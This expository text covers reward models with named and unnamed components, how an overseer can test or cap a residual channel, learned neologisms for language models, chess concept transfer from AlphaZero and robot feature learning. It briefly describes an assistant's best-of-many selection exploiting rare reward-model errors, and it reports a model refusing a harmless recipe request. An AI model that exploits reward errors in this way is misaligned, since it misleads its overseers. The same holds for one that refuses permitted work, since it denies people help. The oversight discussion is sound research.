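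*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a score for overall preference alongside scores for named attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. All the scores come from the same internal representation of the response, so training on one kind of label can improve the other scores. Because the overall score is not a sum of the named ones, a response can score well overall and poorly on every attribute. An overseer who sees this knows that the overall score reflects something the attributes don't cover, but can't tell from the scores what it is.

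Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, start from an unnamed representation and add named features to it. Their reward for response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f)

Here h is a text embedding and f contains four measurements: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. The last term lets the text and the measurements affect each other's weight. The researchers tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpful and harmless responses on which short lists of features had done worst. Adding all four measurements to the best model raised its AUC from 0.74 to 0.84 and its pairwise accuracy from 72 to 83 per cent. Adding only toxicity raised the AUC to 0.80, and adding only length raised it to 0.77.

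These gains are surprisingly large for features that hardly differ between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and both groups had refusal rates of 72 to 73 per cent. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the features matter in combination with one another and with the text. All four can be calculated from text the model already had, so the gain shows that the model had failed to extract them. It is little evidence of how much of people's preferences can be named. Knowing how well the four features predict choices by themselves would help answer that, but the paper reports results only for the text alone and for the text with features.

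The last term also makes the weights harder to interpret. Suppose toxicity has a weight of −2, but the interaction adds 3 when a response quotes an insult to explain why it was hurtful. Toxicity then raises the reward of that response by 1. Someone who looked only at φ would think toxicity always lowers the reward.

### A language model with a leftover

Guide Labs, an AI company, has built a named part and an unnamed part into a language model from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the model, Steerling-8B. Just before it scores the possible words for a position in a text, it writes its internal state h as a sum:

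h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from about 33,000 known concepts, which an automated system labelled throughout the training text. The second, u, comes from about 100,000 concepts, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, that the model learned without labels. The third, ε, is a residual channel for whatever is left over. The final step is linear, so each word's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

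The split is exact because Madsen and colleagues define ε as h − k − u, so its exactness doesn't show that the concepts are useful. Any internal state can be split this way, even with useless concepts, in which case the predictions would depend entirely on ε. Training pushes the model to use its concepts by randomly removing ε, so that the model can't depend on it. Larger versions of the model relied more on concepts and less on ε for their predictions. In Debot and Marra's tests on CelebA, randomly removing the channel during training also made a model less dependent on it, though their penalty reduced that dependence more.

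Using concepts appears to make Steerling-8B only modestly less capable. It scored within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and that difference in computing power may explain some of the gap.

To check the names of known concepts, the researchers showed people the words most associated with a concept and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5. The automated system's names averaged 3.98, names that other people had suggested 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. The study tests whether a name suits a set of words, so a concept could pass and still be active in passages where its name doesn't apply.

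*Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) traces harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, to the named concepts behind them and suppresses those concepts. If the discovered concepts or the leftover contain similar information, suppressing the named concept won't remove it, just as correcting "warm" did not change the channel in the sarcastic letter. Steerling-8B predicts text rather than preferences, so its results can't show whether 33,000 concepts are enough to describe what people want. But researchers could use a linear reward model built on its internal state to calculate how many points each part contributed to every comparison, and so how often the leftover decided the outcome.

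### What an overseer can check

An overseer can test much of a reward even when part of it has no name. They can compare the concept predictions with people's labels, supply wrong concepts to see whether the score changes, and count how many rankings change when the channel is off. If the reward is a sum, they can also find the comparisons that the channel decided and ask people to judge them again, to see whether people stand by what the channel learned.

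An overseer can also limit the channel's influence without understanding it. Suppose the letter reader's channel can add or subtract at most one point, so that letters with s get +1 and letters without it get −1. The channel then cannot overturn a lead of more than two points on warmth and brevity. The capped reward ranks 25 of the 27 pairs correctly and ties on the other two, which gives an expected accuracy of 96 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the list alone. The cap works well here because s is worth only three points. If s mattered ten times as much as warmth, the same cap would exclude most of what the reader wants.

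Correcting the channel is much harder. A person can find that "This letter is warm" is false, but they can't correct an unnamed value of 0.7 because it has no stated meaning. They can only supply more comparisons and retrain the model. They also can't tell from the channel's contents whether it responds to s or to something that has only correlated with s so far, such as a certain kind of opening sentence.

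A high independence score doesn't remove this risk, because it averages over ordinary inputs. Suppose the channel gives an undeserved top score to one draft in a hundred, and an assistant writes 200 drafts and sends the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 200 gets an undeserved top score is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The overseer would need to test the drafts the assistant selects, where the channel's rare mistakes will be common.

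It is also unclear how far the findings about image classifiers carry over to reward models. Debot and Marra tested only images and leave language to future work. Laguna and colleagues' reward model has no channel, and Oprea and Bâra don't report how their model behaves with its channel turned off. Reward models may well rely on a channel more than image classifiers do, because the short lists of features in Movva and colleagues' study left much unexplained. If the channel turned out to carry a familiar quality, an overseer could move that quality onto the list.

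## Adding new words to the vocabulary

If a residual channel carries something that has no name, an overseer could try to coin one. People sometimes do this successfully for one another, as with "sexual harassment". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, which they call neologisms, for people and language models to use with each other.

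They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Even a concept that both seem to share, such as "sentiment" or "high-quality code", may cover different cases for each. Their example of a concept that only a machine had is move 37 in a 2016 game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found some support for the premise in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. The early layers of a strong chess model encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the deeper layers did so with only 50 to 65 per cent. The deeper layers may still contain those concepts in a form that is harder to read.

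A new word has to be abstract enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and so is too broad to be informative. A word for u, the reader's overall liking for a letter, is also too broad because it doesn't help explain what to change. A word for s would meet both requirements if the same quality also mattered in apologies and thank-you notes.

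Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a concept at length. They concede that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions don't combine easily with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". If such a description exists, a new word makes it easier for people to say what they want but doesn't let them specify anything new. A new word does that only when it names a quality nobody can describe, like s, and its meaning then has to come from examples.

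### Training a word from examples

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into an embedding before processing it. Hewitt and colleagues add a word as follows:

1. Create a new token and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word.
2. Write instructions that contain the token, and pair each with two answers, one that shows the intended quality (chosen) and one that doesn't (rejected).
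3. Adjust the token's embedding to favour the chosen answers, and leave the rest of the model fixed.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

Step 3 can use the Bradley–Terry penalty from reward modelling. The score r of an answer y to a prompt x is now

r(x, y) = β log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

where p is the model's current probability of giving that answer, p₀ is its probability before training, and β is a constant. An answer's score rises as the new embedding makes it more likely.

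The letter reader could teach s to a model in this way by choosing between pairs of letters, without describing anything. They could then ask for "a short letter with s" or a letter with more s. But the embedding will capture whatever distinguishes the chosen letters from the rejected ones, so if the letters with s are also shorter, the new word will partly mean "short".

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced "ensure" with a new token in instructions such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". The original model, a version of Google's Gemma, never met the length limits on the test questions. With the new token, many more of its answers did.

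The second experiment trained a token for variety. A stronger model wrote several different answers to each question, and training favoured each new answer over the one before it. The researchers tested the token by having Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69). Without the new token, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent after 100 tries. With the token, its guesses were much more varied and its chance was much higher.

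Length and variety already have names, so neither experiment dealt with a gap in human vocabulary. Gemma had already learned the ordinary words, but its outputs didn't reliably follow them.

A third experiment went in the other direction, using a new token to teach people about the machine. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained the token to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense scored 3.8 on average, and those requested as "extremely not" good scored 3.2. When someone asked for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused. This showed the researchers something about Gemma's standards, since refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

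### Asking a model what its new word means

If a model could explain a word it had learned from examples, it might give people a description of s that they couldn't write themselves. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They trained new words for seven simple qualities and asked the model for synonyms and longer descriptions. They then replaced the new word in a prompt with each synonym or description to see whether it had the same effect. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's usual behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour shown in the training examples.

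| Quality | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words, but a stronger model helped write them. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and the stronger model turned the answers into a single instruction. The stronger model could also see how Gemma answered similar questions without the new word, so it may have worked out some meanings from Gemma's behaviour rather than from its explanations. The researchers suspect this happened with "like".

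A description can also pass this test without matching the word's meaning. The description for wrong answers was a request for random words, misspellings and refusals to engage. Such answers are wrong, and they scored higher for wrongness than the training examples, but they would be useless to someone who wanted plausible mistakes for a quiz.

Some synonyms change how models respond but don't explain the word to people. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers, and a person reading "lack" would have no idea that it meant brevity. Yet asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

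The most relevant test used a quality that is easy to measure but hard to recognise: whether Gemini would give an answer a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with a new word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. So a word can stand for a quality that people would struggle to describe. The researchers trained this word together with words for "short" and "containing numbers", using some examples that had more than one of the qualities. When they asked for all three qualities at once, the new words had a combined score of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for examples in the prompt.

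Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found less benefit from new words for qualities that plain English can describe. They trained words for short answers and child-friendly answers on Mistral 7B, another small model. For short answers, ordinary instructions closed 95 per cent of the gap between the model's default answers and the training examples, and the new word closed 96 per cent. For child-friendly answers, the figures were 86 and 69 per cent. Using both words together reduced the child-friendly figure from 69 to 23 per cent, perhaps because the training data didn't include combinations. When Park and colleagues asked the model what the child-friendly word meant, it sometimes made up further words, including "poornessily".

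### Chess concepts without names

People can also learn a machine's concept from examples, without a word or a description for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), four chess grandmasters who had all held world championship titles learned concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself.

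The researchers looked for concepts that explain AlphaZero's plans:

1. They took the sequence of moves AlphaZero rated best in a position, along with some worse alternatives, and recorded the network's internal state z at each step.
2. They searched for a list of numbers v for which v·z was higher along the best sequence than along the alternatives. They kept the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that most entries would be zero. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.
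3. They collected other positions where the same v separated the best sequence from a worse one. These became examples of the concept.
4. They checked whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in these positions, could learn the concept from some of the examples and apply it to the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
5. They tried to reconstruct each remaining v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. If the human patterns did as well or better, they dropped the concept, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

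Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, which were never named or explained. They then studied AlphaZero's moves for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
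| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, or an average of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but that can't be right, because whole-number changes that fit these results have a standard error of at least 0.3. The evidence for an improvement is therefore weaker than it appears in the paper.

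It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned, because seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have shown whether the examples of each concept mattered.

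In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, which would fit much of good chess. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. If that was more than luck, the grandmaster learned something from the examples that the description doesn't convey.

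The study is modest evidence that people can learn a concept before it has a name. An overseer could use the same procedure on a residual channel by studying pairs of letters that the channel scores very differently, then predicting its scores on new pairs. If the predictions were good, the overseer would have learned what the channel responds to and could decide whether to add a word for it. This learning is easy to check in chess because AlphaZero supplies the answers, but for s, only the reader can say whether someone has understood.

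### Teaching a robot what its list lacks

Robotics researchers have studied the reverse case, where the person has a concept that the machine lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

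The person teaches the robot a new feature with feature traces. They place the arm where the feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and move it to where the feature is absent. Each position should have less of the feature than those before it, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in one experiment, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the amount of the feature replacing how much someone likes an option. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to work out its weight.

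Twelve people taught a simulated robot three features with ten traces each. Rewards built from their features were more accurate in new situations than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations of the whole task. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), however, another method, which learns from demonstrations and corrections, outperformed this one when features were missing. The teacher in that comparison was a simulated person.

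Feature traces need no words, so in principle they could teach s. The reader could take a letter that has s and rewrite it in steps, each version with a little less s. But they would have to notice s first and keep the letter's warmth the same throughout. Bobu and colleagues told their participants which feature to teach, and they warn that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

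More recent work relies more on language. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it or may have been concentrating on something else, so the robot says it is uncertain about this distance and asks for more demonstrations. The robot learned more accurate rewards this way than by asking about features at random. But it can ask only about features already on its list, so the method helps with concepts people overlook, like the objectives that Bond, Carlson and Keeney's students forgot.

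*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a language model to edit a robot's features after a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" It can add a feature for the laptop, generalise it to all electronics, and remove one that no longer matters, such as distance from a wooden bowl. In a simulated task that needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and a method that could only add features scored 0.69, where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

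FLEX requires features that people can put into words, and it works less well for personal or counterintuitive preferences because it relies on the language model's common sense. In both its user study and the earlier one on feature traces, the researchers told participants what to want, so neither shows whether someone can teach a robot a preference they have never managed to identify.

### Objections to a longer vocabulary

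A new word may leave much of the residual. One word is enough if the residual consists only of s, but if it consists of a hundred unrelated and equally important qualities, ten new words leave 90 per cent of it. Movva and colleagues' longer lists of features predicted choices no better than their shorter ones, perhaps because the embedding had already lost whatever else affected those choices.

Labels can also mislead. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that an invented name would have reminded people that the unit might differ from the human concept of sentiment. But someone has to explain an invented name before people can use it, and explanations in existing words can also be wrong, as "lack" was and as many labels for learned features are. Keeping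 the training examples with the word would let people check its meaning.

A shared word also has to mean much the same thing to everyone who uses it. Chess players came to agree on what "fork" and "pin" mean through many games and discussions, whereas a word for s would begin with one reader and one model. If a company put the word in a rubric, its graders would have to learn it from the reader's examples, and they might infer different meanings. A new model would have to learn the word again, because an embedding trained for one model generally won't work in another.

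Even if every word is clear, a long list is hard to oversee. Merker and colleagues warn that asking people about many features when only a few matter tires them and makes their feedback worse. Each feature added to the list also doubles the number of possible sets of overlooked features that their robot has to consider. In the FLEX experiments, the method that only added features got worse over a series of corrections, partly because it accumulated irrelevant ones.

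One reply to these objections is that a vocabulary only needs to cover the distinctions that current decisions depend on. The reader has a preference in 27 pairs of letters. In 12 of those pairs, the two letters are alike in s, and warmth and brevity are enough to rank them all correctly. If every draft under consideration has s, the reader doesn't need a word for it. FLEX's results support this reply, since removing irrelevant features helped keep its performance high.

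But someone has to notice when a new distinction starts to matter. An assistant that optimises for warmth and brevity may start writing letters without s, and the reader, who has no word for what is missing, may notice only that the letters are worse. A robot can treat a push it can't explain as a sign that its list is incomplete, but the push comes only after the robot has done something wrong. That may be early enough to keep a cup from spilling, but a correction to a letter comes too late if the letter has already been posted.
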